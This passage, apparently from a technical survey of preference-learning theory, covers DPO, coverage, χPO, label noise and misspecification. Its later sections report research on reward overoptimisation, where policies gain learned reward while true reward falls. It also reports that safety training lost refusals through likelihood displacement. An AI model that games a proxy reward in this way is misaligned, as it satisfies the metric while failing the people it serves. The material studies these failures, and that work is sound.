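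In the opening example, this design could include the one-in-1,000 answer instead of waiting for it to appear. But the calculation covers every possible response to every prompt, which is feasible for a list of products but not for free text. The paper's experiments do not test the design.

### Experiments with fresh responses

The experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO. On a summarisation task with a small Pythia model, its win rate and reward score improved over five rounds. DPO trained for five passes over the first round's data levelled off early and declined after the first pass.

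A larger test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a separate reward model as the judge. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

These comparisons do not hold n fixed. Every on-policy round adds new labels while the off-policy runs reuse old ones, so part of the 4-point advantage could come from having more labelled pairs. A fairer test would give the off-policy run three batches of fresh pairs from the original model, with the same total number of labels as the on-policy run.

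The paper also studies reward distillation, where the policy learns the reward model's numerical gap between two responses instead of a random label based on that gap. Without label noise, the error in the policy's implied rewards falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. One existing method, REBEL, replaces the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. If each round reached its optimum, K rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by K, so the policy would move past the regularised optimum towards the reward maximiser. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth. A version that corrects for the accumulated change reached 44.1% in the fifth round, which is in the predicted direction but only about a point higher.

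### When a model's own responses are worse data

For some models, a round of training with on-policy data works less well than a round with existing responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, using the same prompts. The static data were existing responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the on-policy data came from the model being trained. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates after one round of DPO.

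| Model | Before | Static data | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Only Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, gained more from its own responses. The differences for the last three models are under 2.5 points, and the results table has no error bars, so the clearest evidence against on-policy data comes from Zephyr.

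The order of the data also mattered for Zephyr. After a round of static data, a second static round added 3.0 points, while an on-policy round instead added 12.5, for a final win rate of 33.3%. Two on-policy rounds reached only 19.2%, and an on-policy round followed by a static one reached 22.2%.

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs varied responses early in training, to learn what people prefer, and high-quality responses later. To separate the effects of variety and quality from whether the data are on-policy, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points and the static data added 12.7. In the second round, after training on static data, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points and the static data added 3.0.

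They also propose a simple test for choosing the data. If the preference model usually prefers the static responses to those of the model being trained, the developer should train on the static ones. The test was wrong for Zephyr after an on-policy round. It favoured on-policy data by 58% to 42%, but static data then added 8.5 points and on-policy data only 5.5.

These results are consistent with the theorem on on-policy DPO. The theorem compares on-policy data with fixed data from the same initial policy, but the static responses came from other models and could have covered the expert better. A weak model might also need a larger batch than it had to pass the threshold. Feature-based coverage could explain why Llama-3's better responses helped Zephyr less at first, since it is hard to learn which features people like from responses that hardly vary. This is only a possible explanation,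 because the experiments measured win rates, not coverage.

### Caution with a fixed dataset

Developers who can't collect new responses can still avoid relying on responses the dataset barely covers. When reward is linear in fixed features, they can use Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, which scores each policy cautiously. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for general policy classes, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which changes one line of DPO.

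The method follows from a link between coverage and reward error. Let m be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy, which also supplied the data. The error in the average reward of another policy π is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\big|\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big|\right) \;\le\; \sqrt{C_\pi\, m}$$

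where C_π is the average density ratio for π. If m is 0.001, the bound is 0.03 for a policy with a constant of 1, but 1.0 for a policy with a constant of 1,000. Subtracting βC_π from the estimated reward gives a cautious score. Whatever the coverage, this score can't exceed the true reward by more than m/(4β).

C_π is also the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, up to a constant shift and scale. The usual KL penalty grows too slowly to limit C_π in the same way as a chi-squared penalty. When a policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than the reference policy does, the log-ratio in the KL penalty is 6.9, while the ratio in the chi-squared penalty is 1,000. χPO therefore replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and caps the resulting difference between the two responses.

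For example, suppose a response with a reference probability of 0.001 has a reward 1 lower than the usual response. If it appears in only one pair, it has a 27% chance of winning by luck. Suppose it wins, and its reward is then estimated to be 1 higher than the usual response's. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy would give the bad response 96% of the time, and the χPO policy would give it 0.9% of the time. The drawback is that χPO would limit the rare response just as much if it really were better.

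Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall in plain reward against any chosen policy is at most of order √(C ln(|Π|/δ)/n), where C is the coverage constant of that policy alone. The corresponding bounds for DPO and other methods without pessimism depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The χPO guarantee requires a model that can represent the best policy under χPO's own penalty, and a β that suits the chosen policy. A developer who doesn't know C can use a β proportional to 1/√n, but the bound then contains C instead of √C. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and it doesn't limit the distance from the regularised optimum that DPO targets.

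Another common remedy is to add a term to DPO that trains the policy to imitate the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues show that this does not give the same guarantee unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

The guarantee requires preferences that follow a reward. Suppose people prefer curry to soup, soup to salad, and salad to curry. No set of rewards fits these preferences, so a natural target is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can take any form, no method can reach such a target using data that cover only the target policy. The data must also show how that policy compares with its possible opponents. A version of χPO that repeatedly plays against itself has a guarantee if the data meet a condition stronger than covering the target but much weaker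 than covering every policy.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating responses usually costs much less than labelling them. In the opening example, 10,000 unlabelled draws would contain about ten copies of the best answer, and the developer could then label the most informative pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) works out which pairs those are when the developer must choose them all before seeing any labels.

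Their policies have smooth scores that depend on p parameters. Let D be the rule for choosing pairs. Once n is large enough, the shortfall of DPO on the penalised objective is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

and no method that uses the same pairs can do better by more than a constant factor. The matrix I measures how much an error in each direction of the parameters changes the expert policy, and Σ_D measures how much the chosen pairs differ in each direction (the dagger denotes an inverse). Since this shortfall is β times reverse KL, the result also applies to distance from the regularised optimum.

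For the policies that Kim and colleagues study, I is the variance of the features among the expert's responses. The trace is therefore the sum, over all directions, of the ratio of variation in the expert's responses to variation in the data. The feature-based coverage constant depends only on the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a label budget is divided between two independent directions. An error in one matters 100 times as much as an error in the other, and each pair provides information about only one direction. If w is the share of labels for the more important direction, the trace is proportional to 1/w + 0.01/(1 − w).

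| Division of labels | Share for the important direction | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.02 |
| In proportion to importance | 99% | 2.02 |
| In proportion to the square root of importance | 91% | 1.21 |

The best division of labels needs 40% fewer labels to reach the same error than either ignoring importance or concentrating almost all the labels on the most important direction. Concentrating them is no better than ignoring importance because the neglected direction becomes too uncertain.

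The ideal rule depends on the expert policy, which the developer doesn't know. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead and prove that the result is within a constant factor of the best, although the factor depends on how far the expert is from the reference policy. The formula also leaves out the fact that labels for lopsided pairs carry less information, which the theorem absorbs into its constants.

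In simulations where the theory holds exactly, the practical rule performed almost as well as the ideal one, and both beat choosing pairs uniformly. Sampling responses from the reference policy, which is the usual way to generate pairs, did worst. It uses most of the labels on responses that the policy is already likely to produce.

With language models, the advantage was consistent but the baselines were weak. For a film-review task, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on only 175 comparisons. In one test they chose these comparisons from 1,000 prompts with one pair each, and in another they chose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave more reward than an arbitrary choice for the same KL divergence from the reference policy. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs chosen from the 160,800 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.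 At all three sampling temperatures tested, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the resulting responses more often than those from a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. These tests did not include methods that choose new pairs as labels arrive, which could use information about the expert from earlier labels.

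## Errors that more data does not remove

More comparisons reduce only estimation error, the part of a policy's error that comes from having a limited sample of labels. The 1/n and 1/√n rates describe how this error falls. Even with unlimited comparisons, a policy can differ from the expert policy because the model cannot represent the expert policy (approximation error), because the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model that training assumes (bias), or because training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss (optimisation error).

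Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a bound that separates these errors. It limits the excess loss, which is the trained policy's expected DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any rule for predicting labels could have. This equals the average KL divergence from people's true preference probabilities to the ones the policy implies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

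$$C\left(\frac{1}{L^2W^2}\right)^{2s/d} + \frac{I}{24} + \left(8R_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right) + \epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$$

The first term is approximation error. L and W set the depth and width of the network that scores responses, s (at most 1) describes how smoothly the best scores vary, and d is the number of dimensions that describe a prompt and response. The second term is the bias from preferences that no rewards fit. The terms in brackets are estimation error, where R_n measures how easily the network can fit random labels and M depends on the largest score it can give. The last term is optimisation error, the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum.

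Only the bracketed terms shrink as n grows. A larger network reduces the first term, though very slowly when d is large, and can increase R_n. With s = 1, doubling the width cuts the first term by 24% when d = 10 but by only 0.07% when d = 4,096. The bound covers the worst-case scores of a given smoothness, so real networks could do much better. It also applies to label predictions, and converting it to a distance from the expert policy would require good coverage.

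### Preferences that no rewards fit

Using rewards to model people's preferences requires those preferences to follow a consistency rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people prefer curry to soup by odds of 2 to 1 (log-odds of 0.69) and soup to salad by the same odds, they must prefer curry to salad by odds of 4 to 1 (log-odds of 1.39).

Suppose instead that people prefer curry to soup, soup to salad and curry to salad, each two times in three. The order is clear, but all three log-odds are 0.69, so no rewards fit them. Wills and colleagues measure the misfit by adding the log-odds of curry against soup, soup against salad and salad against curry. The sum is 0.69 here and would be zero for any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. The quantity I in the bound, which they call triangle-curl, is the average square of this sum over random sets of three responses.

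With unlimited labels and all pairs equally common, the best-fitting rewards imply preferences of 61%, 61% and 72% instead of 67% each. If each pair consists of two independent draws, as the theorem assumes, the excess loss levels off at about 0.0040, close to the bound's 0.0044. DPO still ranks all three pairs correctly. The error is larger if people instead prefer salad to curry two times in three, because the preferences are then cyclic. The best fit gives every response the same reward, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged.

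A larger network cannot reduce this error, but a model that scores pairs of responses instead of single responses could. Changing the target could also reduce it, for example to the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Nobody knows how large the triangle-curl is in real preference data, and Wills and colleagues leave estimating it to future work.

### When the expert is outside the model class

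Even if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the policy model being trained might be unable to represent the expert policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that in this case, with unlimited comparisons, DPO finds the policy whose implied preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights therefore determine which pairs DPO fits well. They wouldn't matter if the policy model could represent the expert, because the expert fits every pair.

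Their counterexample uses the dinner responses curry, soup and salad, whose true rewards are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The model has one parameter, t, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It can therefore make curry more likely than salad only by making soup less likely than salad, whereas the expert policy makes both more likely than salad.

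| Policy | Curry | Soup | Salad | Average reward | Reverse KL from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 0.154 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs soup and salad | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.594 | 0.396 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.443 | 0.234 | 0.322 | 0.777 | 0.103 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.517 | 0.179 | 0.304 | 0.841 | 0.094 |
| Expert | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.990 | 0 |

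When nearly all the comparisons are between soup and salad, DPO makes soup twice as likely as salad. This model can do that only by making curry less likely, so the average reward falls below the reference policy's and the KL divergence from the expert more than doubles. The closest policy this model can reach has a divergence of 0.094, which is approximation error. The other 0.302 of DPO's divergence comes from how it chooses among the available policies. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage isn't the cause.

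If its reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF avoids the extra error because it learns the rewards separately and then finds the best policy available. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a change to DPO that should approximate the same solution when β is large. It adds an adjustable number for each response in the dataset to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on. In the example, curry and soup share an advantage over salad that the model cannot express. The added numbers account for that advantage, so the policy learns only that curry is better than soup.

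Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The results table has no error bars. It also leaves out RLHF, so it doesn't show how closely AuxDPO approximates RLHF.

The theory also doesn't fit this experiment perfectly. AuxDPO penalises extra numbers that overlap with what the policy can learn. But a model with more parameters than the dataset has responses can probably adjust each response independently, so the only extra numbers with no overlap would be zeros. The method's effect would then depend on how weak the penalty is, and the gain could come from the extra numbers absorbing label noise.

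Misspecification should matter most when developers train only a small adapter. Training more of the model's parameters reduces the approximation error, and choosing a balanced set of pairs or using a separate reward model reduces the error that DPO adds.

### What the equivalence of DPO and RLHF assumes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO contains a hidden assumption: the RLHF-optimal policy must give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this requires

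$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

A poor reference policy can violate this condition. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.1 for curry, 0.3 for soup and 0.6 for salad, the regularised optimum at β = 1 gives curry a probability of 0.25 and soup 0.375, although people prefer curry. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data.

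The "only if" part of this claim appears to be wrong. The formula that links rewards to the optimal policy holds whichever response that policy favours. In the example, DPO with unlimited comparisons would also reach 0.25 and 0.375, the same values as RLHF. The condition is still useful for identifying when the shared target ranks a pair differently from people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has the same outcome and describe that outcome as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

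They also argue that DPO can stall before it corrects a bad ranking, because its gradient shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. This is more plausible when the initial error is large. If β = 1 and the rejected response starts out e^10 times as likely as the preferred one, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.00005 by the time the two are equally likely.

More comparisons of the same kind cannot correct a target that ranks a pair wrongly. In the example, any β below 0.63 corrects the ranking by putting curry ahead of soup, and a better reference policy would also help. Yang and colleagues instead add a constraint that favours policies that rank the preferred response higher, which changes the expert policy that training approaches.

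### Randomly flipped labels

Mistakes in recording or judging preferences bias the fitted rewards. Suppose people truly prefer one response 90% of the time, but 10% of labels are flipped at random. The dataset then records that preference at a rate of

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The true log-odds are log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, but the fitted log-odds approach log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52 as n grows. If these are the only two responses, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, the trained policy ends up giving the better response a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.90, and its reverse KL from the expert levels off at 0.029. The expected sampling error falls below 0.029 after about 17 labels on the pair.

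Flips distort strong preferences most:

| True preference | Recorded preference | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Because flips distort some log-odds more than others, they can also create preferences that no rewards fit. In the dinner example, a 10% flip rate changes the log-odds from 0.693, 0.693 and 1.386 to 0.547, 0.547 and 1.046. For rewards to fit, the first two must add up to the third, but they now add up to 1.093 instead of 1.046.

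A developer who knows the flip rate can remove this bias. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.82 and dividing by 0.8 recovers 0.90, although the corrected estimate needs about 2.6 times as many labels for the same precision. The developer can estimate the flip rate by checking labellers on pairs with known answers. Taking the majority of three labels works less well, because it removes genuine disagreement along with mistakes. Here the majority label would match the preference 91.4% of the time, and the fitted log-odds would be 2.37, which is too high.

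### Rankings survive noise better than probabilities

Label flips that make a 90% preference look like 82% don't change which response is better, so theory that counts only wrong rankings gives more encouraging results. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove such a result for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. In their setup, each prompt has a correct one-word answer, such as yes or no. The language model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt cluster around two directions, and γ measures how tight the clusters are.

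After limited training on well-separated clusters, the share of new prompts ranked wrongly is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. The flip rate ε does not appear in this bound, but it must be below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with clean labels, 10% flips require about 1.6 times as many comparisons, 25% flips four times as many and 40% flips 25 times as many.

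Tight clusters matter just as much. With d = 512, the exponential is about 10^(−15) when γ = 1 but 0.47 when γ = 1/8, and a value of 0.47 guarantees almost nothing. Im and Li tested a small linear model with 512 dimensions, 200 to 2,000 samples and flip rates from 0 to 50%. With tight clusters or more samples, accuracy stayed high until the flip rate was substantial, then fell roughly linearly to 50% as the labels became pure noise.

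Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern on statements that a model should accept or reject as its own. Accuracy held up better for a trait where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were a distance of 18.3 apart than for one where the distance was 5.1. The instruction-tuned version was more robust and a smaller Llama model less so, in line with how well each separated the statements. A better representation can therefore partly substitute for a larger dataset. None of these tests measured whether the models recovered how strong the preferences were, and flipped labels continue to bias estimates of that strength.

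### Raters of different competence

How much a set of labels reveals depends on the raters' competence and the number of labels. When people are almost evenly split between two responses, a label that is flipped with probability ε provides (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the reward gap as a clean label. A label from a rater who flips 5% of labels therefore provides 0.81 as much information as a clean one, and a label from a rater who flips 30% provides 0.16 as much. If the developer knows both flip rates, about 50,000 labels from the second rater provide as much information as 10,000 from the first.

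Some raters are less sensitive to quality without making random errors. Suppose their choices depend on reward gaps only half as strongly as they should. Im and Li's model of uncertain labels includes this case. DPO then learns gaps half the true size, which has the same effect as doubling β. In the dinner example at β = 0.5, the policy would approach a curry probability of 0.571 instead of the expert's 0.762. If all raters share this weakness, more labels from them can't reveal it, because sensitive raters judging smaller gaps would produce the same data.

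*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation by Agnihotri (2025), presents two learning algorithms that account for rater competence. Both start from existing comparisons by raters of varying competence and then collect new data. They use posterior sampling, repeatedly drawing a reward function that is plausible given the evidence and acting on it. The first, for problems where reward is linear in known features, substantially reduced the reward lost during learning. The second learns from comparisons of whole sequences of actions. Agnihotri bounds how far its final policy falls short of the best possible reward, but this bound does not guarantee closeness to an expert policy.

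### Pairs with only one label

DPO can also fail when it fits its training data too well. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Zayats and colleagues analysed datasets in which each response appears in only one comparison, assuming that the model could adjust each response's probability independently.

When a pair of responses has only one label, the observed preference is 100% and its log-odds are infinite, so no finite reward gap minimises the DPO loss on that pair. The regularisation strength β can slow the growth of the gap but cannot stop it. At β = 0.1, an implied reward gap of 5 already multiplies the odds between the two responses by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

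The loss approaches its lowest value whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and those of preferred responses stay above zero. A policy can therefore make the preferred responses extremely rare and give nearly all the probability to responses that never appear in the data. Adding comparisons between new responses doesn't prevent this, because each new reward gap also has just one label.

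Repeated labels on the same pair solve this problem, because any disagreement among them makes the best-fitting gap finite. If people prefer one response two times in three, the chance that ten labels all agree is only 1.7%. Fisch and colleagues propose a different remedy, reward distillation, which replaces the labels with a reward model's gaps. These targets are finite, but the reward model is trained on the same one-sided labels, so it needs some regularisation, such as early stopping, to keep the gaps reasonable.

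They also add a penalty on the forward KL from the reference policy to the trained policy, which discourages the trained policy from making the reference policy's usual responses very rare. Their methods outperformed DPO and IPO on summarisation data with an artificial bias towards longer or shorter summaries, and performed similarly to them on unbiased data.

Gopalan and colleagues later showed that DPO can also fail with unlimited labels on every pair. They assume that the model can't give every possible response to every prompt an independent probability, which is true of a large language model. But a large language model can also fit 100,000 comparisons almost perfectly, as Fisch and colleagues assume, so both problems could affect the same model.

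### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs. Much of the probability went to "Yes".

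The proposed explanation concerns how a model represents words. The model gives each word a vector and scores the word by how well that vector matches the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors lie on a single line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes". The table shows the effect of moving the state by 2 in that direction.

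| Word | Probability before | Change in log-score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | −2 | 0.24 |
| Never | 0.10 | −4 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.05 | +2 | 0.76 |

"No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen even though the model usually gives the wrong answer.

Displacement can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons designed to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Displacement tends to be worst when the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. Training on a smaller dataset without the most similar pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that raises the probability of preferred responses.

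A response's probability can correctly fall even when people prefer it to an alternative. In the dinner example, people prefer soup to salad two times in three, yet at β = 0.5 the expert gives soup a probability of 0.19, down from 0.33 in the reference policy, because curry is better still. In a counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues, exact minimisation of the loss makes the best response less likely and the second-best more likely, so displacement doesn't require a failure of gradient descent. Wills and colleagues point out that ranking accuracy depends only on ratios between responses' probabilities, so it can't detect displacement.

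### Training for a limited number of steps

Training usually stops long before the gaps that Fisch and colleagues describe become extreme. For a single pair on a fixed representation, the gap r grows at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^r), so reaching r takes time proportional to r + e^r − 1. A gap of 10 therefore takes about 145 times as long as a gap of 5. Stopping early is a form of regularisation, but some pairs may need more training when others have already had too much.

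An earlier paper, Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyses what a model learns in a limited number of steps. When only the last layer changes, the gap for training pair j grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_i \sigma(-r_i)\,a_{ij}\,k_{ij}$$

Here k_ij measures the similarity between the model's representations of prompts i and j, and a_ij is positive if the two comparisons favour the same answer and negative if they favour opposite ones. Each comparison therefore helps with similar prompts that have the same answer, and its influence fades as its own gap grows. The same formula applies to new prompts, which is how training on some statements can teach a model to judge others.

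The paper covers datasets that teach many concepts at once, such as personality traits and political views. Its guarantees depend on the number of concepts and on how similar the responses are across them. More samples per concept shorten the training needed for a given level of accuracy. Doubling the dataset size by doubling the number of concepts doesn't have this benefit, because the number of samples per concept stays the same.

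*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* (2025) studies training to the minimum of the DPO loss with a model that can represent the true preferences. It proves that each step of gradient descent reduces the remaining error by at least a constant factor. If 100 steps halve the error, 1,000 steps cut it about a thousandfold, so the number of steps only needs to grow with the logarithm of the dataset size n to keep up with falling estimation error. The learned reward gaps also converge to the true ones.

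The speed of convergence depends partly on which responses the dataset compares. If each response is a point and each compared pair is a line between two points, convergence is faster when the points are well connected and none has too many lines. Gradient descent on such problems typically takes a number of steps proportional to the largest number of lines at any point divided by a standard measure of connectivity. For 15 responses, this measure is 15 if the dataset includes all 105 pairs but only 0.044 if it compares the responses in a chain of 14 pairs, so the chain would take about 49 times as many steps. If the responses form separate pairs, as in the analysis by Fisch and colleagues, the connectivity is zero and this convergence rate gives no guarantee.

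## The most reward that a given number of comparisons can support

Developers often care more about how much a policy improves on the reference policy they started with than about how closely it matches an expert policy. The reward gained over the reference policy depends on how far training moves the policy and on how well the comparisons indicate which way to move it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combines both factors in one formula. In their model, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so even 500 times as many comparisons may not double it.

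### Overoptimisation and the amount of data

Overoptimisation is a fall in gold reward, the reward that an experiment treats as true, as a policy is optimised further against a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward and the labels. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against them using reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

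Let d be the square root of KL(trained‖reference). With fitted constants a and b, which differ between the two methods, the gain in gold reward followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(a - b \log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

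More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but a and b followed no clean trend as the dataset grew, so the paper has no formula for the effect of n. Reward models of every size predicted labels barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Repeating the data did not help pass this threshold. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

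Two years later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation comparisons, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each at seven regularisation strengths. They measured win rates as judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well.

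With weak regularisation, runs often reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then declined. Later checkpoints had seen more comparisons but had also moved further from the reference policy, and Rafailov and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they did not train on datasets of different sizes. The decline therefore doesn't show that the remaining comparisons were harmful.

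They trace part of the problem to what comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose two labellers disagree about curry and soup, nobody compares either with salad, and the reference policy is uniform. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes curry and soup equally likely, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and salad 98%. So probability can move to responses outside the dataset even when the labels on a pair conflict.

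### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain is at most proportional to √KL if rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the regularised optimum π*. It follows from the DPO derivation, where the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this over responses from π*, and subtracting its average over responses from π_ref, removes the constant:

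$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big)$$

In the dinner example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.431 and 0.560. Half their sum is about 0.495, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.693 to 1.188.

The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives exactly the √KL scaling in one important case, although they say it disproves that scaling. Suppose rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (a number in this section, not the logistic function). The regularised optimum then shifts the distribution up by σ²/β without changing its shape, so the gain is σ²/β. Both divergences equal σ²/(2β²). If we call this value K, the gain is σ√(2K). The square-root scaling fails for other distributions. For example, if rewards have a maximum, the gain must level off as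 the policy approaches that maximum.

These formulas assume that the learner optimises the true reward. With a learned reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss of gold reward can grow as the error in the learned reward increases and as β falls. Neither paper connects that error to the number of comparisons.

### A limit set by the data

The model of Aouad and colleagues makes this connection. It has a large pool of possible responses, and each response's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a new prompt with probability p. The learner sees n comparisons (the paper writes M), chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. It then chooses among the suitable responses, keeping the average KL(trained‖reference) within a budget K. The reference policy ignores rewards, so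 its average reward is μ. The trained policy's gain Δ over μ satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pn)\}}$$

The proof has one half for each quantity in the minimum. The half for K uses a standard inequality, which holds for any distributions P and Q and any function f:

$$\mathbb{E}_P(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big(e^{f}\big)$$

Let P describe the trained policy's choices, Q the reference policy's, and f = t(R − μ), where R is the chosen response's reward and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy, R is an ordinary normal draw, so the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

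$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Choosing the best of eight responses by their true rewards gains 1.42 standard deviations on average, while the bound at its KL of 1.20 is 1.55.

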